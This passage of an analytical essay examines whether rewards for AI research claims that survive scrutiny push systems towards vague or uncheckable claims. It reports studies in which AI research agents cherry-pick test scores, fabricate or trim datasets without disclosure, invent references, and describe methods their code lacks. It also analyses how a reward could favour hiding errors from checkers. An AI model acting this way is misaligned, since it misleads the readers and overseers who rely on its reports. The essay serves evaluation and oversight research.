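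A model can therefore raise its precision by leaving out the claims it is least sure of. Dropping claims at random wouldn't help. If every claim has a 95% chance of being right, expected precision is 95% whether the answer has three claims or 20.

A survival reward penalises detail more when it requires a whole paper to be free of flags. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong and checkers catch every error, a paper with three claims survives 86% of the time, but a paper with 20 survives 36%. Making fewer claims would then raise a system's chance of reward even if it couldn't tell which of its claims were weak.

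Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to stop a model from gaming precision. If an answer contains *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, the reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. *W* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the original model and 0 otherwise, which discourages irrelevant answers. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ.

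As a useful side effect, the added 1 also lowers the score of the 18-out-of-20 answer to 0.86 and that of the three-claim answer to 0.75, so the longer answer scores higher. But an answer with seven claims, all supported, beats both with 0.875.

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on six sets of factual questions. The table shows averages across the six. The win rate is how often a judge model rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

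| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitating the most precise of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Reward for all three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
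| Reward for all three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The clearest loss of detail came when Chen and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose by 11 points, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter. Some of that fall may have come from the new answer format that the model learned at the same stage.

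According to the paper, a reward for precision alone can lead to much shorter answers, but that didn't happen in this comparison. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, and unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.1. The added 1 may have helped, since it lowers the score of a three-claim answer by 25 points and that of a 30-claim answer by only about three.

Instead, the model's answers became less relevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this worse, because the model could earn it with general statements that were true but irrelevant. The version that Chen and colleagues present as their main result gives no weight to detail and relies on precision and relevance.

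These results are encouraging for using a checker as a reward, because the model made far fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones. But only automated checkers, not humans, assessed the answers. Chen and colleagues used a different version of the fact-checking program for the final evaluation, which reduces the risk that the model had merely adapted to one program's quirks.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles missing detail differently, using a checklist of facts prepared before training along with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. A checklist can help with questions whose answers are already in reference works, but nobody could write one in advance for a new scientific finding.

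### Guaranteeing correctness by saying less

Developers can also deliberately trade detail for accuracy. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a filter that deletes uncertain claims from a finished answer until the answer is correct with a probability the user chooses.

Suppose a user wants at least 80% of answers to contain no errors. The method splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, for example by generating five more answers and counting how many repeat it. People label the claims in a set of sample answers as right or wrong. For each sample answer, the method finds the lowest cutoff that removes every wrong claim. With 50 sample answers, it takes the 41st lowest of the 50 cutoffs. In a new answer, it then deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff.

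If the new questions could be shuffled together with the sample questions without changing the statistics, at least 80% of the filtered answers will be free of errors on average. The proof doesn't depend on how good the confidence scores are. With bad scores, the filter has to delete more, but an empty answer always counts as correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on answers from GPT-4. For biographies, it raised the share of error-free answers from 25–30% to about 80% by removing about half of the claims. The share rose by about 15 points for questions people typed into Google, where the filter removed a quarter of the claims, and by about as much for mathematics problems, where it removed a tenth. In a biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, the filter removed his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian, but kept his dates, his region and the fact that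 he was a political activist.

Deleting steps from a chain of reasoning can leave the rest hard to follow. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method so that the remaining claims are coherent as well as factual. Deletion also doesn't work for an answer with only one claim, since it leaves nothing behind.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make claims vaguer instead. They sample many answers to the same question, start a set with the most common one, and gradually add similar answers. A language model then writes a claim broad enough to cover the whole set. They also trained a small model to do this rewriting directly. When the required confidence was low, it left "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" unchanged. At a higher level it gave only the year, and at a still higher level it wrote that he was born on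 a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

That last version rules out almost nothing, which is the weakness Popper saw in vague claims. But the model kept the founding date of the United States exact at every level, presumably because its sampled answers agreed. Vagueness used this way gives readers honest information about how much the model knows.

Vagueness can also distort comparisons between models. Jiang and colleagues changed the grading instructions so that a claim wouldn't lose marks for being less specific than the correct answer. They report that a small model using their method then scored higher in accuracy than GPT-4o on a set of difficult factual questions. A reader who saw only the two accuracy scores could easily conclude that the small model knew more.

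With both methods, the user sets the required level of confidence and can measure what is lost by meeting it, for example as the share of claims deleted. Under a survival reward, a system could move towards the same vague wording without anyone choosing it, and no part of the reward would discourage this.

### Where a survival reward differs

In all these experiments, as with a survival reward, the score depends on what a limited checker finds. But the experiments' checks take seconds or minutes instead of years, so a model gets feedback on thousands of outputs. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 questions to train their question-answering model. At the retraction rates Oransky estimates, the same number of published papers would produce fewer than 20 retractions, so a model would learn very slowly from them, either to be accurate or to avoid detection.

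A predictor trained on old retraction records would make the set-up much more like Wen's. It would score each new paper without rerunning anything, much as the reward models scored arguments without access to the passage when persuasive errors appeared.

Known answers help developers too. Wen and colleagues had an answer for every question and a full set of tests for every program, so they could see that correctness had barely changed. A developer with only the evaluators' verdicts would have seen approval of the programs rise by 14 points and probably taken this for progress.

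Factual scores and survival rewards also treat unverifiable claims differently. The precision score counts a claim as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it, and Mohri and Hashimoto count unverifiable claims as wrong. A survival reward gives such claims full credit. The factual scores therefore discourage factual claims that can't be confirmed, but not subjective statements. Mohri and Hashimoto count subjective statements as correct, and the program that Chen and colleagues used looks only for verifiable claims. A model could replace a risky fact with a remark that someone was "widely admired" without being penalised.

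Finally, evaluators checked every answer in these experiments, so the results show how training affects checkability but provide little evidence about attention. None of the experiments let a model choose a subject that few people would read about. The answer about Leon Wildes comes closest, because the model moved from a person it knew little about to a field of law where it could be right. The relevance reward countered this by comparing each answer with the question. A research system that chooses its own topics has no set question for a judge to compare its output with.

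## Can the claims of today's AI research systems be checked?

In the experiments on language models, researchers set every question and evaluators saw every answer. An AI research system makes many of the choices about what to test and what to show readers itself. Between forming a hypothesis and drafting the paper, it may write and run many versions of the experiment. It scores these versions internally and develops or reports the ones that score best. When it writes the paper, it selects which numbers and comparisons to mention. Readers see only what gets through both rounds of selection, unless the developers also release the code and the logs, which record what the system did at each stage.

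### How systems choose what to report

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures of success, and running many experiments but reporting only those with the best test results. To make sure neither system had been exposed to the task before, they invented one in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. For example, a string might need exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

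For the benchmark test, the researchers offered each system 20 versions of the task under random names and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it picked any. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly until the researchers told it the best previous score on each benchmark. The share of its choices at the easiest of five difficulty levels then rose from 18% to 47%.

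To detect leaks, the researchers mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a program that hadn't seen the test data could score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 cut down the supplied dataset or made up a new one, sometimes without disclosing it in the paper, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it either time. The researchers found no sign that either system favoured measures that made its results look better, although the order of the measures in the instructions affected which ones the systems reported.

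Researchers normally develop a program using training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues gave each system's internal scoring step five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on all three sets of data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. A scoring step that ignored test data would have made the same choices as before. The table shows how often each system chose the experiments at either end of the ranking, in 200 trials per column.

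| Training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst of the five | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The highest of several test scores is partly luck, so a paper that relies on it will tend to overstate how well the method works. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions the system tried, which a paper describing only the best version doesn't include.

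### What logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs and code help a checker. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had it. Where the two systems had rarely or never shown a pitfall, the researchers introduced it by altering the code and logs. A language model then judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

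| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless to this checker, since guessing would be right half the time. The largest improvement was for leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. Carlisle found a similar pattern in clinical trials once he had the patients' records. The evidence from AI systems is more controlled but more artificial. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a human expert might learn more from the paper than this checker did.

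The last row of the table suggests that withholding helps a system only when enough of its projects are flawed. Suppose a scorer counts every flag from this checker against the system. If 20% of the system's projects are flawed, the checker flags 45% of all its projects from the papers alone and 40% with full access, so the system does better by releasing everything. If half are flawed, the checker flags 46% from the papers alone and 54% with full access, so the system does better by withholding. The two policies are equally good when about 31% of projects are flawed.

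Openness benefits the more accurate system here because the checker guesses when it lacks evidence, and many of its guesses count against sound work. Journals don't retract papers on a guess. If the checker reports only errors it can demonstrate, withholding evidence is again the safer policy for every system.

### Claims without records

Even with the logs, a checker may be unable to connect a claim to the experiment behind it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, a research system that stores these connections as it works. The paper defines *claim drift* as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments it cites. Suppose a system plans to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but its code replaces the model instead. The claim has drifted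 if the system's paper still credits the result to the correction, but the system can avoid this by rewriting the claim to match the code.

The team audited XCIENTIST and three other systems (EvoScientist, InternAgent-1.5 and The AI Scientist v2) on three computing tasks. For each claim, a language model checked up to three things: whether the cited literature supports the idea, whether the code matches the described method, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. The audit's drift rate is the share of checks that confirmed a mismatch or couldn't be settled from the records. Drift rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% for XCIENTIST and from 10% to 100% for the other systems, all of which had higher rates than XCIENTIST in each of the nine combinations of task and check.

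Most of the difference came from XCIENTIST having fewer unverifiable claims. The table gives the total counts across all nine combinations. The last column comes from a later review, in which a model with web access looked for more evidence on every claim the audit had left unverifiable.

| System | Checks | Mismatches confirmed in the audit | Unverifiable in the audit | Of these, mismatched on later review |
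|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |

A survival reward would count only the confirmed mismatches. After the audit, these made up 0.9% of checks for EvoScientist and 0.8% for XCIENTIST. The two systems would have looked about equally reliable because the auditors couldn't settle half of EvoScientist's claims. After the later review, the rates were 8.1% for EvoScientist and 1.1% for XCIENTIST.

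These counts also bear on the carelessness hypothesis. For the three comparison systems together, the audit settled 172 checks and found 14 mismatches (8%). It left another 172 unsettled, and the later review found 34 mismatches among those (20%). Claims with poor records therefore appear to have been wrong more than twice as often. However, the later review used a stronger search and didn't re-examine the claims the audit had settled, so it might have found more mismatches among those too. The review also found support for most of the unsettled claims (113 of 172).

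Wang and colleagues were auditing their own system, XCIENTIST, whose records included linked documents that may have made its claims easier to trace. Each system was also judged on its own claims, which differed in content. People re-examined 20 of the automated judgments with access to further evidence and upheld 14.

### Clear papers with weak support

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 papers from five AI research systems, including the team's own system of the same name. The papers covered five problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of sending data between cloud providers. An automated reviewer rated each paper from 1 to 4 on several qualities. Every system's papers averaged highest on clarity (2.5 to 3.1) and lowest or near lowest on soundness (1.1 to 2.3). No human reviewers scored the papers, but the team's audit of the code gives independent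 reasons to doubt the papers.

The team reran each program and compared its score with the one in the paper. For the four problems with repeatable scores, all 12 ScientistOne papers matched, but only five of the 12 from The AI Scientist v2 did. In four of the seven that didn't match, the writing step had used the score of a different version of the program. In one case the chosen program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, although one of the four papers understated its result.

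They also compared each paper's description of its method with the code. The description and code matched in 14 of 15 ScientistOne papers but in only 3 of 15 from a system called AutoResearchClaw. AutoResearchClaw's writing step has no access to the program's logic, so it describes methods that the code doesn't implement.

Many of these errors are easy to expose. In papers by another system, DeepScientist, 42 of 201 references were to publications that don't exist, which anyone can find out with a search. A system that had learned to avoid detection would be unlikely to invent references or report exact scores that its own code contradicts. These errors are therefore evidence that today's systems don't yet lean strongly towards claims that are hard to check.

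ScientistOne shows how a system could start to favour claims that are hard to check. Before it finishes a paper, it compares each claim with its recorded source, then rewrites or deletes the claims that fail. It can match a number to a line in the log, but there is no such line for a phrase like "near-optimal". Meng and colleagues found that exaggerations of this sort got past the system's checks in papers that the automated reviewer rejected. Repeated filtering could therefore leave errors mostly in a paper's imprecise wording. The team didn't count such phrases with and without the filter, so it's unclear whether filtering made them more common or just failed to remove them.

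### Running a paper's code

An automated checker can go further by running the experiments itself. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that splits a paper into claims, compares them with earlier literature, reworks derivations and runs the paper's code where there is any. It labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, so a claim that nobody can check doesn't pass as sound.

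FactReview was tested on 300 papers, 52 of them generated by AI. It mistakenly labelled as supported 6.8% of the claims that human annotators had judged flawed or questionable. Codex, a general-purpose coding agent given the same instructions, did so for 15.3% of these claims, and a language model that judged the claims in a single step did so for 29.6%.

FactReview tried to run the code for the 28 papers that had it. Eleven papers lacked files or other resources, nine had problems with the software environment, and seven had code that crashed (some had more than one problem). After repairs, FactReview completed at least one experiment for 14 papers and obtained usable evidence about a claim for eight. The presence of code is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can check a paper.

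When the code did run, it could reveal problems that were not apparent from the paper. One paper claimed that users could control computer-generated city scenes by writing instructions. FactReview ran the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and found that the program passed the same descriptions to the part that draws the textures in both cases. The single-step model had labelled the claim as supported.

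Yue and colleagues also asked ten graduate students with reviewing experience to assess 36 papers. Working alone, the students did not verify 54% of the claims they identified. In a separate comparison, reviewers without help found 5.6 known problems per paper in 96 minutes, while reviewers who had FactReview's report found 9.4 in 25 minutes. In Kiri and colleagues' game, reducing the effort of checking by this much could be enough to make colleagues start checking again.

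### Do AI reviewers push systems to overclaim?

A paper usually has to satisfy reviewers before it faces years of scrutiny, and reviewers may dislike the hedged wording that would protect it later. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 100 papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference and used a program to rewrite their main claims in cautious, neutral and bold language. Two AI models scored each version from 0 to 10. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score.

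| Version | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Cautious wording lowered scores by 0.39 points on average. Training a system on scores like these, as Weng and colleagues trained CycleResearcher on simulated reviews, would reward it for hedging less, which would counteract the pressure towards vagueness. But it would not reward overclaiming, because bold versions also scored slightly below the originals. GPT 5.1 penalised bold wording almost as much as cautious wording.

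Caution also differs from vagueness. "The drug may lower blood pressure by 8 to 12 points" is cautious but fairly specific, and calling a result "near-optimal" is confident but hard to refute. If a developer rewarded a system for reviewers' approval and for claims that survive later scrutiny, the system could do well on both by making confident claims that lack detail. The experiment varied only how strongly the papers asserted their claims, so it doesn't show how AI reviewers would respond to missing detail.

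### Easy and hard claims from the same system

Research systems differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about checkability. Comparing claims from one system avoids part of this problem.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers, then writes reports in which every statement cites code or a publication. Scientists judged 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited code or publications. The team published the percentages in the table, and the counts are calculated from them.

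| Type of statement | Statements | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 57.9% |

The synthesis statements, which interpret results in light of earlier work, were wrong most often and are probably the hardest for readers to check. In one run, Kosmos studied chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. The data showed how much of each chemical was present but not how fast cells were making it, so even a reader with all the data and code couldn't tell whether this was right. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion isn't definitive.

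If readers catch errors in analysis more often than errors in interpretation, a survival reward would push a system like Kosmos towards the type of statement it gets wrong most. The size of the accuracy gap is uncertain, partly because the sample had only 19 synthesis statements, whose true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. The scientists also applied a different test to each type of statement and had to choose between "supported" and "refuted", so some of the refuted interpretations may have been matters of opinion. Interpretation is difficult for human scientists too, so a system could do it badly even without a survival reward.

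Some AI-generated proofs in mathematics, by contrast, can be checked by computer. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance, but they don't have to search a Lean proof for a faulty step.

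Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, because of a sign error in one that affected two others, and that it revised 14 more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. Neither account makes clear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs, which we would need to know to compare manuscripts by how easily they can be checked.

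A survival reward given at that point would have gone to 719 of the 722 manuscripts, or 99.6%. That figure is very weak evidence of how many are correct. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

Releasing so many papers at once also leaves less attention for each, because only a few mathematicians are competent to check any one of them. Some of the manuscripts are hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the one on a favourite problem. A Lean proof helps most in such cases, since a computer can check an argument that no reader has managed to follow.

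International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve too. Selection does less damage here than in the experiments that Luo and colleagues studied, because a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed. But the failures would help readers judge a proof that nobody has checked, because an apparent success is more likely to be a mistake if the model nearly always fails at that kind of problem.

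### Reward or ordinary incompetence?

None of these studies separates the effect of a reward for surviving scrutiny from ordinary incompetence, because they examined finished systems and none trained a system on whether its claims survived. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, all five systems used the same underlying language model, yet the described method matched the code in only 3 of 15 papers for the worst system and 14 of 15 for the best. The difference must have come largely from how developers had arranged the steps, such as whether the writing step had access to the code.

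Luo and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause by reversing the test scores and changing nothing else. Their result shows that an internal reward affects which experiments a system reports, but not that it makes the reported claims harder to check. Wen and colleagues varied the reward itself, but for short answers and programs rather than research papers.

A developer could combine the two approaches by training two copies of a research system, one against a checker that sees only the paper and the other against a checker that also sees the logs and code. Auditing both copies' papers, logs and code would then show whether the copy whose checker saw only the paper was less accurate than the other, or made the same number of errors but wrote more vaguely and kept poorer records.

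## Can rewards take account of how hard a claim was tested?

A survival reward gives a paper that nobody read the same score as one that three rival groups tried and failed to refute. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that we have no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything to rule out the ways it could be false. She uses the term "bad evidence, no test" for cases where the data agree with a claim but the method was practically guaranteed to produce that agreement.

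One of her examples is a set of cancer trials at Duke University that over 100 patients joined between 2007 and 2010. Two researchers had built a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. A student had objected that they kept only the samples that fitted best and removed more than half of the originals. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance. The original check could hardly have exposed this flaw, so passing it was very weak evidence that the model worked.

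Mayo restates her two-part requirement in *Severe Testing* (2025). The data must agree with the claim, and the test must be one that the claim would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. *Severity*, the second part, measures how capable the test was of exposing an error. For a claim that nobody has flagged, severity corresponds roughly to the detection probability *d*.

### Paying more when an error would have been caught

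A developer could base a reward on Mayo's principle by giving each unflagged claim a score equal to the probability that it is correct. Mayo doesn't propose a reward, and the rule below is an illustration, not a published scheme. It assumes that the scorer knows *d* and that checkers never flag a correct claim.

Let *e*₀ be the error rate that the scorer assumes. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, with an error rate of 0.3 and *d* at 0.5, 850 claims went unflagged and 700 of those were correct. If *e*₀ is 0.3, an unflagged claim therefore earns 700/850, or 0.82. In general,

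payout = (1 − *e*₀)/(1 − *e*₀*d*)

and a flagged claim earns nothing. At *d* = 0, survival carries no information and the payout is 0.70, the scorer's starting estimate. At *d* = 0.9 it is 0.96.

A system with a true error rate of *e* survives with probability 1 − *ed*, so its expected reward is

(1 − *ed*)(1 − *e*₀)/(1 − *e*₀*d*)

To see whether checkability pays, take the slope of this expression as *d* changes:

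(1 − *e*₀)(*e*₀ − *e*)/(1 − *e*₀*d*)²

Everything here is positive except possibly *e*₀ − *e*, so a system more accurate than the scorer assumed gains by making its work easier to check, and a less accurate one loses. The table shows expected rewards with *e*₀ = 0.3, first for the payout above and then for its square.

| True error rate | Payout, *d* = 0 | Payout, *d* = 0.5 | Payout, *d* = 0.9 | Squared, *d* = 0 | Squared, *d* = 0.5 | Squared, *d* = 0.9 |
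|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Under the uncorrected survival formula, a system that hid everything earned 1. The correction lowers this to 0.70, and a system must be both accurate and checkable to earn more. But a system that is wrong half the time still earns the most by hiding, and once it hides, it again gains nothing from becoming more accurate.

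The middle row is also a problem. A scorer who estimates error rates well will set *e*₀ close to the system's true rate, and there the incentive to make checkable claims disappears. Squaring the reward restores that incentive. Raising *d* from 0 to 0.9 then increases the expected reward for any system with an error rate below about 52%, instead of 30%. But a sound claim that nobody can check receives only 0.49, so the developer would push systems away from subjects where checking is difficult, even important ones.

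The range narrows further if checkers sometimes flag correct claims. If they flag 10% of the correct claims they examine, the unsquared payout favours checkable work only for systems with error rates below about 22%.

### Probable claims and well-tested claims

Mayo would probably object that this payout measures the wrong thing. In *Power and Severity* (2018), another part of the same book, she criticises judging research findings by the probability that a positive result is true. Airport security can use such a figure, because the chance that an alarm is real depends on the scanner and on the share of bags that are dangerous, but for a scientific hypothesis nobody can say which population to count.

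She gives the example of Isaac, a student who passes a test of readiness for college. Nearly every ready student passes, and so do 5% of the unready ones. If only one student in 1,000 in his town is ready, the probability that Isaac is ready is only 2%. A student from a well-prepared suburb with the same result on the same test would be much more likely to be ready.

The assumed error rate *e*₀ has the same weakness. If the scorer sets *e*₀ at 0.02 for unambitious claims because they are rarely wrong, those claims would earn 0.98 even if nobody could check them. Mayo warns that judging research this way encourages scientists to play safe. Using one *e*₀ for all claims removes this advantage, but careful fields are then penalised for the mistakes of careless ones.

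A developer could reward severity itself by giving an unflagged claim a reward of *d*. The expected reward is then *d*(1 − *ed*). An uncheckable claim earns nothing, and a system with an error rate of 0.3 expects 0.43 at *d* = 0.5 and 0.66 at *d* = 0.9. Making claims more checkable raises the expected reward unless checkers flag over half of the system's claims. The scorer no longer needs *e*₀, but true claims that nobody can test yet earn nothing, and obvious claims that anyone can confirm score very well. Mayo says that severity isn't the goal of science, because many true claims are trivial. Either rule would need a separate score for how informative a claim is.

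According to Mayo, many Bayesian statisticians think severity should not count, because they hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under each hypothesis. This makes little difference to the reward, because the data here are the absence of a flag, which has probability 1 if the claim is correct and 1 − *d* if it is wrong. Bayesians therefore also need *d*. The dispute matters more when a system runs many experiments and reports the best, as in the tests by Luo and colleagues, because Mayo counts that search against the result.

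### Larger penalties for errors that are rarely caught

A developer could adjust the penalty for being caught instead of the reward for survival. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. For someone indifferent to risk, only the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment matters, so a 5% chance of a $2,000 fine deters as much as a certain $100 fine. Since police and courts are expensive, it would be cheapest to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily.

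For research, the developer could pay 1 for every claim and deduct 1/*d* for each flag. The expected score is

1 − *ed*(1/*d*) = 1 − *e*

The detection probability cancels out, so a system gains nothing by hiding errors. The scorer also doesn't have to assume an error rate. False flags still lower the score, but they no longer favour concealment as long as correct claims are falsely flagged at a rate proportional to *d*.

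Multiplying the penalty to account for missed errors makes scores noisier. At *d* = 0.05, the multiplier is 20. Suppose a system with an error rate of 0.3 publishes 100 claims. Its expected average score is 0.70, but it can expect only 1.5 flags, and each flag lowers the average by 0.20. It has a 22% chance of receiving no flags and therefore a perfect score. The developer would need about 2,400 claims to measure the system's average with a standard error of 0.05, compared with 84 if checkers caught every error.

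Selection makes the noise worse. If a developer tries ten such systems and keeps the best scorer, there is about a 92% chance that at least one has a perfect record. Capping the penalty would reduce the noise but bring back the original problem. With a cap of 5, a system gains if it can push *d* below 0.2. No penalty works at *d* = 0, because nobody ever raises a flag.

Becker also explains why heavy punishment might deter less than expected. People who like taking risks respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and he reads the crime statistics of the time as evidence that most offenders like taking risks. Juries may also hesitate to convict when punishments are harsh. An editor might similarly hesitate to retract one paper if the retraction cancelled the reward for 20 others.

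Scaled penalties work best with random full-access audits, because the developer sets the audit rate and doesn't have to guess it. If auditors check one claim in four, a penalty of only 4 is enough, provided that they find the errors in those claims. The developer can also commit to keeping that rate when penalties rise, whereas Lacetera and Zirulia found that readers then check less.

### Estimating detection with planted errors

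Without such audits, the scorer has to estimate *d*. One way is to plant errors in copies of papers, give the copies to checkers who don't know where the errors are, and count how many they find. If the checkers find 14 of 40 planted errors, the estimate is 0.35. If they also find 21 genuine errors in the same papers, and genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers contained about 60 genuine errors and the checkers missed about 39 of them.

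Forty errors give only a rough estimate of *d*, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.50. Across that range, the payout for an unflagged claim would vary from 0.75 to 0.82 if *e*₀ is 0.3, while the scaled penalty would vary from 2 to 4.5. Mistakes in *d* therefore affect the payout much less than the penalty.

The test also measures only checkability, because the scorer asked these checkers to read the papers. If a published paper has a 10% chance of attracting one competent checker, *d* is 0.035 rather than 0.35.

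Human reviewers have done badly in such tests. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, describes one in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, who found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors on average. In a 1998 study described in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of eight errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that in another test, 68% of the reviewers of a fictitious manuscript didn't notice that its results failed to support its conclusions.

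Checkers also differ widely in ways an average doesn't show. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a test in which nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one of the nine errors. When a paper has only one reader, a scorer can't assume that this reader will perform like the average reviewer.

AI reviewers vary even more. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all 11 together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of pre-registration (a public plan filed before the study) and a statement that the authors had reported every measure. Without these, readers had no assurance against selective reporting, but no system mentioned that they were missing.

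In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning (ML). They compared 12 reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers and runs calculations. The table shows the share of errors found by Skepthical and by GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

| Planted error | Skepthical, astrophysics | Skepthical, ML | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, ML |
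|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% | 53.3% | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 91.1% | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| General | 82.2% | 84.4% | 72.7% | 84.4% |

GPT-5.5 found three times as many citation errors in machine learning as in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know the machine-learning literature better and that more of the errors planted in that field could be caught with general knowledge. A scorer who measured *d* on machine-learning papers and applied it to astrophysics would overestimate how well the astrophysics citations had been checked.

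The number of errors a checker finds also depends on its instructions. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked simply for a referee report and 61% when given detailed instructions. Any estimate of *d* is therefore specific to the checker and instructions used.

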